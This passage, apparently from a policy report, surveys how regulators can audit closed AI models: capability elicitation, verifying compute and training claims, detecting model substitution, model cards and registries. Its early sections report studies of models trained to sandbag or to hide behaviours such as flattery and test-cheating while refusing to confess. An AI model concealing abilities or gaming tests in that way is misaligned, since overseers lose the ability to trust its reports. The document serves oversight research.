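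A regulator can use this result even though the investigators lost. Regulators usually need to know how much a model can do, not whether it was hiding that ability, and fine-tuning on a few correct answers measures capability directly. The main limitation is that someone has to supply the correct answers, which is a problem if the task is to design a weapon. Models with a trained-in password may also be easier to unlock than models that underperform without having been deliberately trained to.

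In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

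| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model has to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but made the agent slightly worse on the models trained most strongly against confessing. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely found it by chatting, and no white-box tool helped, but with the tool that wrote the user's side of the conversation, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model.

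This is good evidence that evaluators should use black-box methods that need few resources before they ask for more access, but weaker evidence that a model's internals are useless. The agent often had the clue it needed and missed it. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests. A tool that reads activations turned up clues about the formatting of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might do better. The successful tools require controls that an ordinary chat page doesn't offer, so a regulator would still have to negotiate for those controls.

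Fine-tuning is clearly better than prompting for measuring a suppressed ability, but activation readings have not yet been shown to be a good way to find unknown behaviours. A regulator with limited bargaining power should therefore ask for fine-tuning access first.

### What still needs the weights

Some tests require operations that usually only the holder of the weights can run. Evaluators need gradients to search for prompts, control over the training objective to reward one behaviour while holding others fixed, and the ability to edit individual weights to find out what a thief could do by removing parts of the network. Tracing how a model reaches an answer may require full access to read and change its internals; one researcher told Bucknall and Trager in 2023 that for such work "you'd need everything".

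Few of these tests require a copy of the weights, because structured access can cover them. A regulator has a stronger case for holding a copy if it can't rely on the developer to run the operations faithfully, or if it wants to keep studying a model that the developer plans to delete. But a copy wouldn't guarantee an answer. The investigators in the sandbagging game had direct access to the models and could train them on up to 16 correct examples per test, and they still got three of the five wrong.

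## How declarations can be checked

Most of what a regulator knows about a closed model comes from its developer, which estimates the compute, describes the data and tells evaluators which version they are testing. A developer that understates its compute may escape the AI Act's most demanding duties. An open letter of November 2026 asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims. According to Uuk, its signatories include The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell.

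### Checking a declared training run

Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways of cheating on compute. A developer may understate the size of a training run or not declare the run at all. A regulator can catch an understatement by testing the developer's figures against each other and against outside records, but it has to look for the chips to find an undeclared run.

The easiest way to test a declared run is to compare the hardware estimate with the architecture estimate. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat only a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. The AI Office could then ask for the inputs to each formula.

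This comparison catches mistakes better than it catches lies. Take the earlier example of a model with 200 billion parameters, 17 trillion training tokens and a true total of 2.04 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer reported 7.5 trillion tokens, and 26.5 days of training instead of 60, both formulas would give about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Looking for a tenfold gap is also far too loose a test for models near the threshold, where halving the figure is enough to change a model's class.

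Electricity use provides a third estimate. Suppose each of the developer's 10,000 chips, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. Sixty days of training would use about 20 gigawatt-hours, while 26.5 days would use about 9. A regulator with the electricity records could ask what the other 11 gigawatt-hours were for. The developer might truthfully answer that it ran experiments or served customers, so the records need to be detailed enough to separate one job from another. Energy use is also only a rough guide to how much useful arithmetic the chips did, since they draw a lot of power even when they are poorly utilised.

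Cloud companies hold records that the developer did not write. These records show how many chips each customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. Renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several weeks suggests a large training run. A regulator can use the records to calculate the most compute the customer could have used, but not how much of it went into one model.

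A developer can get around this check by splitting a run between several cloud companies. Some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider, which makes the records less independent. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help to compel disclosure. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud providers for records to support their declarations.

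Outsiders can also estimate compute without anyone's cooperation. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are typically off by about a factor of two, which is accurate enough for spot checks on models declared to be far below the threshold. If a developer declares 10^24 FLOP and the scores suggest 2 × 10^25, the regulator has good reason to ask questions. But if the developer declares 8 × 10^24, the estimate is too imprecise to tell which side of the threshold the model is on. High scores can also have an innocent explanation, such as distillation from a larger model.

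### Finding an undeclared run

Few companies have enough chips for a training run above the EU's threshold, and large clusters are concentrated in a few places. A regulator could therefore keep a map of clusters and their owners. Some of the information is public, such as Meta's announcement that it was buying 350,000 H100 chips. Chip makers could report large sales, and satellite images or energy data might reveal unreported clusters. Erben and colleagues would reserve satellite and energy monitoring for companies suspected of persistent fraud, because it is intrusive.

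A reporting rule can miss large training runs if its threshold is too high. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster that size performs 10^25 FLOP in three days. A cluster with a tenth as many chips would have been exempt, but could perform the same amount of computation in a month.

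Developers that rent their chips would not appear on a map of chip owners. To find them, regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. A regulator could use the map and the customer list to decide whom to question, but neither proves that anyone trained a model, since the same chips can run existing models for users.

Employees may know about both understated and undeclared runs. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. Brundage and colleagues also propose paying rewards to people who disclose unaccounted compute. An engineer who knows that a training run lasted 60 days could expose the false figure of 26.5 days above, even though the developer's two formulas agree. But a regulator can't control when tip-offs arrive, and the lack of one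 is only weak evidence that a developer's declarations are accurate and complete.

### Membership tests

A membership test assesses whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it learns from, so the tester measures the loss on the text and compares it with the loss on similar texts that the model can't have seen, or with another model's loss on the same text. An unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the data. For a closed model, the tester normally needs token probabilities from the developer.

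The signal that a text was in the training data is weak in large models, because they typically train on each text only once or a few times among trillions of tokens. The loss depends much more on how predictable the text is than on whether the model was trained on it. Web pages also quote and copy each other, so the training data may contain half the sentences of an article that was not itself included. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested several methods on open models with up to 12 billion parameters and known training data. In most settings, the methods barely did better than guessing. Some apparent successes came from comparing older texts in the data with newer ones outside it, which lets a test succeed by detecting a text's age.

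Pooling many texts can make it easier to detect whether they were in the training data. Suppose training lowers the loss on an article by a twentieth of the typical variation between articles (one standard deviation). A tester given one article from the training data and one from outside it, who guessed that the one with the lower loss was the training article, would be right 51.4% of the time. With about 5,000 articles of each kind, a standard statistical test would detect the difference four times out of five. A newspaper might have that many articles, but it would also need 5,000 comparable ones that it knows the model never saw, and a novelist with three books could not use this method.

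Checking whether a developer removed hazardous biology from its training data is even harder for a regulator, because failing to detect a virology paper with a membership test is almost no evidence that the paper was absent.

### Training transcripts

A developer could give much better evidence by keeping a training transcript. This consists of the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. A verifier can then re-run parts of the training and check whether they produce the recorded weights.

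*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes making transcripts part of a larger monitoring system. Software built into AI chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights in memory. Inspectors would check whether the developer's transcripts accounted for those snapshots, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a secret cluster. Erben and colleagues think a complete system like this could be highly effective against understated and undeclared runs. But the technology is not available yet, and the system would need cooperation from governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers around the world.

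In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, also from 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud describe how to check the transcript itself. The verifier picks a segment of training between two checkpoints, retrains from the earlier one on the listed data, and compares the result with the later one. The two match only approximately, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. The verifier must therefore allow some tolerance, which a cheat can try to exploit.

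The other check uses the fact that a model fits a text unusually well just after training on it. The verifier measures the loss on some of the listed texts at successive checkpoints and looks for a dip just after the developer says the model trained on them. This works better than an ordinary membership test because the verifier can compare many checkpoints, not only the finished model. The developer also has to commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the data, so it can't choose a convenient order later. In experiments on small models such as GPT-2, these checks caught every attack known from earlier research on proofs of training, along with some new ones.

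The cost depends on how much cheating the verifier wants to catch. Suppose the transcript of the 2.04 × 10^25 FLOP run has 10,000 segments, and the developer has faked 5% of them. If the verifier re-runs 59 randomly chosen segments, it has a 95% chance of hitting at least one fake. This takes 0.6% of the original compute, or about 85,000 hours on one H100, which comes to roughly $250,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. The developer must also store the checkpoints. The weights alone take up 400 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 4 petabytes in total, and an exact re-run needs other data from the training algorithm.

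Random re-runs are unlikely to find small changes. If the developer has faked only one of the 10,000 segments, 59 re-runs have a 0.6% chance of finding it. One segment is large enough to hide harmful data, since it contains 1.7 billion tokens and Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples to make GPT-4o hostile. Transcripts are therefore much better for checking the amount of compute and the main data sources than for ruling out a small, harmful addition. The verifier can partly make up for this by measuring the loss on a few texts from every segment, because running a model takes less compute than training it.

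The verifier also needs access to the data and the checkpoints, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Re-running the segments on the developer's servers under structured access would protect these secrets, but the verifier would then have to trust those servers.

### Whether the model on sale is the one that was tested

In spring 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released in LMArena, a public ranking in which users vote on answers from competing models. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that no specific rule prohibited entering a customized version. Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental" but had not explained that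 its results didn't apply to the freely available model. In a podcast that Willison also quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that the released version had no such tuning and so ranked lower.

LMArena could add the released Maverick to its ranking because the weights were public. When the weights are closed, an evaluator has only an interface and a model name, and the model can change while the name stays the same. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) use this case in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* to argue that an evaluation is of little use if nobody can tell which system it covered.

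Outsiders can't rely on developers' own labels to detect a change in a model's weights. OpenAI returned a code with each answer that was supposed to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 of these codes. Even the most stable name, a dated version that should have been fixed, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of answers. The codes may have changed because the servers or software changed, rather than the weights, but an outsider can't tell. OpenAI has since marked the feature as deprecated.

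An evaluator can check whether an interface runs a particular model by comparing its answers with answers from a reference copy of that model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect several answers from each source to each of 20 to 25 prompts. For each prompt, they compare the answers in pairs and count the positions where both have the same token or character. If both sets come from the same model, answers should match about as well between the sets as within them.

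Suppose that, on average, two answers from the reference model match in 12 positions, two answers from the interface also match in 12, but an answer from the model and an answer from the interface match in only 9. The test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To see whether chance could easily produce a value this large, the evaluator shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the evaluator concludes that the sets probably came from different models.

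With ten answers per prompt, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the changes that Gao and colleagues made deliberately, such as storing the weights less precisely or adding a hidden watermark to the text. It nearly always detected a switch to a different company's model, but detected a switch between some related Llama models only about three times in four. In summer 2024, the team tested 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Percy Liang, a member of the team, co-founded Together AI, whose interfaces all passed. The company did not see the work before publication.

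For a closed model, the developer has to provide the reference for comparison. An evaluator with access before release can save the model's answers, run the same prompts on the public version, and repeat this every month.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's identity with questions about obscure facts that the model only just knows. It keeps the questions that the model answers consistently, even if the answer is wrong. Other models are less likely to repeat those errors. The method caught all 155 cases in which a cheaper or similarly priced model had been substituted, with no false alarms in 16 controls. It also flagged 7 of 28 interfaces sold by resellers. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the questions are ready.

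A dishonest provider could substitute a different model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) checks for individual answers that would be very unlikely from the claimed model. When 10% of answers came from a substitute, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on 26 honest interfaces. To use it on a closed model, an outsider would need the developer to score each answer with that model.

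False alarms are a larger problem than these results suggest. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested services for coding agents, whose providers may legitimately change the system prompt or switch reasoning off. With reasoning off, the test by Gao and colleagues always rejected an honest service running the open model Qwen3.5-27B. With reasoning on, the test by Fang and colleagues rejected it in 67.5% of audits, although its designers had found no false alarms in their own 30 trials under six configurations. Collecting more answers made false alarms more common, because differences in settings are easier to detect in a larger sample.

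Lu and colleagues propose that the provider list its permitted configurations in advance. The auditor then rejects the claim only if none of those configurations explains the evidence. On the same Qwen model, this cut the rate of false accusations from 68.6% to 1.4%.

The solution suits customers who want the model they paid for, but a safety regulator needs something stricter. A new system prompt or a different reasoning mode can change how a model behaves, so an evaluation of one permitted configuration may not apply to another. If a statistical test flags such a change, the regulator may need to repeat its evaluation even if the developer has not substituted another model. A developer could also deceive the regulator by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the approved model, so evaluators should keep changing them.

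### Cryptographic proofs and secure enclaves

Cryptography could replace these statistical inferences with near certainty. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights that would change if the weights did. It then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to an answer, showing that the committed weights produced that answer to that prompt without revealing the weights. If the answers given to evaluators and customers match the same commitment, they came from the same weights. The proof doesn't show that the model is safe, and it covers filters and system prompts only if the developer includes them in the commitment.

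The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is the amount of computing needed to produce them. Gao and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which a proof for one prediction by a small image-recognition network took 41 minutes. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove a calculation that a language model with 13 billion parameters normally does in a fraction of a second. A regulator could reduce the computing needed by demanding proofs for only a random sample of answers, but leading models are much larger than these. Brundage and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that zero-knowledge proofs still needed to become more efficient to be practical at scale.

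Secure enclaves take far less computation to run. The processor measures the software and weights loaded into its protected area and signs a report on them, called an attestation. It also signs the answers with a key tied to that report. An auditor can then check that an answer came from a particular configuration, because any change to the software or weights produces a different report. In a 2024 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, enclave protection on H100 chips slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. The Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite trial of August 2026 showed that an enclave can run a commercial model during an evaluation. Using enclaves for every customer would be much harder. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it would require suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that AI services don't yet have.

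An enclave also requires more trust than a proof. The auditor has to trust the chip maker's design and, according to Ristea and Mavroudis, has no protection against a developer that controls the whole attestation system. Developers that own their data centres can physically tamper with the machines, which an outside attacker usually can't do. An enclave is therefore good evidence that there were no unannounced updates or careless substitutions, but weaker evidence if the developer is willing to attack its own hardware.

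### The four assurance levels

No single check covers everything, so an audit's readers need to know how much of its conclusion depends on the developer's word. To show this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit justifies, unlike Charnock and colleagues' access levels. The costs below are Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates.

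| Level | Time and cost | What auditors examine | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One system, through queries and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access, compute records, staff interviews, a repeat of some of the company's own tests | That their samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
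| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models with white-box access, all major training runs, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The hardware itself, surprise inspections, work by several independent teams | That nobody has found an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography |

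After three weeks of testing, AAL-1 auditors might report no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They would miss abilities that take skill to elicit, and anything the company had hidden. At AAL-2, auditors would also use statistical tests like those above to confirm that the deployed model is the one they examined. They could catch sloppy practices and selective reporting of good results, but probably not a secret training run.

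Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that summer looks closer to AAL-1, since it relied on access to the model and the company's answers to a questionnaire.

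The authors think the upper two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible, for three reasons. First, auditors at these levels must know that they have seen everything relevant, which is very hard to prove when an employee could carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. Second, they need information that the company has good reasons to keep secret, and the tools for checking it without revealing it, such as enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, are not ready for the largest models. Third, they must detect changes as they happen, because a company can switch off a safeguard the day after an inspection. The authors think AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 with large investments, but they call both dates uncertain.

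Some of the gap could be closed without new technology. American regulators place inspectors inside nuclear power plants and the largest banks, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work inside AI companies the same way, with at least as much access as ordinary employees. The European Commission can already demand white-box access to a model under evaluation, which meets AAL-3's requirement for depth of access. But AAL-3 also requires access to all the company's other models and training runs, and examining one model can't reveal what the company has left out.

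## Model cards as instruments of oversight

A model card is a document in which a developer describes how a model was made, its uses, its test results and its limits. Developers began publishing model cards voluntarily, and much of what the public knows about closed models still comes from these cards. EU law now requires developers to record many of the same facts for regulators.

### From two pages to a long report

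Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in 2019. They intended the cards to let people compare models on fairness as well as accuracy, and to help regulators work out what to ask. Their card has nine fields: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance (such as a person's age), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) mentions a concern that a model card serves engineers and regulators better than the people the model affects.

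The model card was meant to be a page or two long, with results broken down by group, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). One of the original examples was a program that detects smiles. Suppose such a program is right about 98% of the younger people, who appear in five-sixths of the test photos, but only 80% of the older people, who appear in the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 95%, which hides its higher error rate for older people.

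This format suits a model with one task, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no single error rate, and most people reach it through a product with filters and tools. Developers therefore began to test the whole system for particular dangers and to publish the results in "system cards". Anthropic's card for Claude 4, from May 2025, is about 120 pages long.

Shorter cards are still common on Hugging Face. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 of them and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and compute requirements. Only about 60% covered uses the model was not meant for.

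### What one system card answers

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) contains a lot of evidence on some of the questions a grade depends on and much less on others.

OpenAI's model card for Astra is most useful on how the model tends to behave. It gives the number of runs as well as the number of failures, so a regulator can calculate its own margins of error. The regulator still has to allow for how often Astra's outputs mention being tested. The card is less useful on what Astra can do, because black-box tests are better at proving abilities than at ruling them out.

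To judge a model's safeguards, a regulator would want to repeat the developer's tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) credits OpenAI as one of only three companies that published evaluations of how well their safeguards work. But no company published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those evaluations.

A system card is a poor source on security against theft, because a list of precautions doesn't show which attackers they would stop. Regulators also can't learn from a card written for a model's release how many people will use the model.

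OpenAI describes Astra's training data in broad categories in a separate summary. Training compute is a single number that developers could easily include in a system card, but OpenAI disclosed nothing about compute for o3, the model that Wan and colleagues graded.

### The EU's form

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, covers most of what system cards leave out. Each field has boxes that show who may receive the answer.

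| Subject | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, versions, release dates, models it builds on, evidence of authenticity | The same | The same, without the evidence of authenticity |
| Size and design | Number of parameters to two significant figures; architecture; main design choices | A range for the number of parameters; architecture; main design choices | A range for the number of parameters; architecture |
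| Inputs and outputs | Types and maximum sizes | Types | Types and maximum sizes |
| Distribution | Channels and level of access; licence; other material released, such as code | Channels and level of access; licence | Channels and types of licence open to them; other material released, such as code |
| Use | Acceptable-use policy; intended or prohibited uses; suitable or unsuitable products | The same | The same, with the hardware, software and other means they need |
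| Training process | Main stages and the reasons for key choices | The same | Nothing |
| Data | Types and sources; amount to two significant figures; selection, main characteristics and processing; checks for unsuitable sources and bias | The same, with the amount to one significant figure | Types, sources and processing |
| Compute and time | FLOP to two significant figures; days and chip-days; how the developer measured the compute | Order of magnitude; range of months; how the developer measured the compute | Nothing |
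| Energy and running costs | Energy used in training; compute for a benchmark task | The same | Nothing |

The public has no right to see this documentation. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing parts of it, although they must separately publish a summary of their training data. Companies that build on a model receive the information meant for them without having to ask. The AI Office must request the information meant for it, and may request only what it strictly needs. National authorities request information through the AI Office, mainly when they are checking a high-risk product built on another company's model.

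The form has no fields for test results, safeguards or security against theft, so it overlaps little with a system card. For systemic-risk models, the Code has a separate document called the Model Report. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that this report must describe how the developer intends the model to behave, including which instructions take priority and which topics it should refuse. A regulator can then compare test results with that description.

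The field for evidence of authenticity is weak for models offered as a service, because the developer can give just a web address, which doesn't prove which weights are running behind it. If the developer distributes the model as files, it can instead give a code calculated from those files, which changes if the files change.

The form turns a voluntary document into a regulatory one. Signing the Code is optional, but Article 53 of the AI Act requires the documentation either way, and a developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies by some other means. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI has to do this for transparency because it signed only the safety and security chapter.

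Signatories also take on duties that don't come with an ordinary model card (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page). They must update the documentation when relevant facts change, check its quality, and protect it from unintended alterations. They must keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market, so the AI Office can see what they recorded at release. If a company building on the model needs more information to understand its abilities and limits, the developer normally has 14 days to provide it.

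### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known measure of what developers make public. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues graded 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four of the indicators cover the data, compute and other resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and the company's policies.

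The researchers approached 23 companies. Seven submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The table gives the share of indicators that selected companies satisfied.

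| Developer and model | How it got its data | Properties of the data | Compute | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
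| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% | 32% | 37% |

Of the 13 companies, only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. The companies thought to have used the most compute were also the most secretive about it. Eight disclosed nothing about the size, languages or subject matter of their data. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers couldn't tell how much this overlap had raised the scores.

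The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the revised ones were stricter. Several of the companies were also new to the index. In 2024, all 14 companies had submitted reports, which often contained previously unpublished information. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* highlights Meta's fall from 60 to 31, but the criteria changed between those two scores as well. Withdrawn disclosures are clearer evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

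A total score is also a poor way to grade a model. A developer earns as many points for naming its compute supplier as for disclosing how much compute it used, and it can get full marks on risk while reporting alarming results.

Documentation scores also depend on which questions are asked. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, graded the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the AI Act. The average was 64%, and two of Meta's small Llama 3.2 models got 74%. That is more than twice Meta's score on the index, although the index graded a different model, Llama 4. A regulator would learn more from the answers to the few questions it cares about than from an overall score.

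The index was also finished before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and before the AI Office could impose fines, so it can't show whether either has made companies more open.

### Selective, late and missing results

Developers choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Twelve of the 13 companies in the index published results on their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues point to developers' incentives, since good capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue over it.

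Model cards can leave out serious harms. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators for information on child sexual abuse material. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 had sections on it. The paper acknowledges that the other developers may still have safeguards, but a regulator could not tell from their cards.

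The EU's Code limits developers' freedom to choose their own tests for systemic-risk models, which is usually defended on the grounds that developers know their models best. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also generally bring in independent evaluators for new models. Developers still have a lot of freedom over methods. The AI Office can ask for the full results, but the public can't, and Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

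Developers publish some model cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, although the public could already use the model. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

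OpenAI's argument is reasonable in principle, since a long report on every minor model would take time away from testing the important ones. But the developer decides which models are minor and which releases count as experiments. A legal duty leaves the developer less discretion. In California, a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, as Kodama and Chen note. The EU's Code requires a full risk assessment before a systemic-risk model goes on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The developer reports on it to the AI Office, so the public may still have to wait.

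### Scores that nobody can compare

Test scores are often impossible to compare, although Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would let people compare models. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collects about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as temperature or maximum answer length. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outside testers reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers reported none.

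These settings can change a score considerably. When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A lead of two or three points in a developer's card is therefore weak evidence that its model is better. Only one party had published a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so usually nobody can check a score against another party's result. The figures for missing settings may be somewhat too high, because the results came from a shared database whose contributors may not have copied every detail from the original documents.

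A regulator can avoid the problem by running the same test on both models itself. If it lacks the time, it can at least ask each developer for the test settings and the model's individual answers.

### Cards that go out of date

A model card describes a model at one moment, but developers keep changing their products. When an update changed GPT-4o's behaviour but not its name, readers of its original card would have had no warning. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and the same must be true of a developer's own report.

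All 13 companies in the index publish a change log, which helps. But six of them, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, have not disclosed how they number and retire versions, so readers of their logs may struggle to tell which version a test result applies to. The EU's requirement to update the documentation form is a better remedy, but the form goes to regulators and business customers, who may not pass on what they learn.

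### Proposals for better cards

Ghosh and colleagues want to report each score with a record of where it came from. GPT-5's 99.4% on "MATH", for example, is its accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a version of the test included in a collection by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Their system attaches this information to each result and flags missing settings. It fills in the record from existing databases because developers have rarely adopted forms they must complete by hand. But it can't recover settings that nobody published, so a regulator would still have to require their disclosure.

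*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "Safety Card" with standard fields for models whose weights are public. The developer ticks boxes to show which kinds of safety training it used, whether the feedback came from people or another AI, and how much of the AI's feedback people checked. The source of the feedback matters because a model trained on another AI's judgements may pick up that AI's blind spots. None of these fields depends on the weights being public, so regulators could request the same information about closed models.

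A developer can still give false answers in a model card's standard fields. A regulator could also require a named executive to sign specific claims, as US executives do for their companies' accounts, which would make it easier to hold someone responsible for a false statement. The developer could add a digital signature to reveal later edits, and a hash (a short code calculated from the weights) to tie the card to one version of the model. Outsiders would need a secure enclave or a cryptographic proof to check that the public service runs that version.

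Brundage and colleagues propose keeping audit findings current by stating the conditions under which they hold and treating them as lapsed when those conditions change. A model card could work the same way. If a developer tested a model without internet access and later added a web browser, the card's cyberattack results would lapse until the developer repeated the tests.

One objection is that developers change their products too often to rewrite a long report each time. Brundage and colleagues would combine automated monitoring for small, frequent changes with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. The regulator would have to define a major change in advance, for example as any new tool or any further training of the weights. Otherwise the developer could avoid updating the report by calling a change minor.

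## Registries of AI models

A registry is an official database in which developers must enter a model and specified facts about it. It would alert regulators to new models, whereas a model card is useful only to a regulator that already knows the model exists. Governments already keep registries of pesticides, medical devices and companies that handle nuclear material. China has a registry for AI services, while the EU and New York require much narrower filings from developers of the largest models.

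### How a registry would work

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed registering models slightly more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model at the time. Developers would tell the government in confidence about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) worked out the details, and *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) restated the case. Hadfield wrote or co-wrote all three, so they aren't independent support for the idea. The 2023 article discloses that Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018.

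McKernon and colleagues suggest that a developer should have to register a model that meets any of four conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 10^14 training tokens
- at least 10^12 parameters active during use
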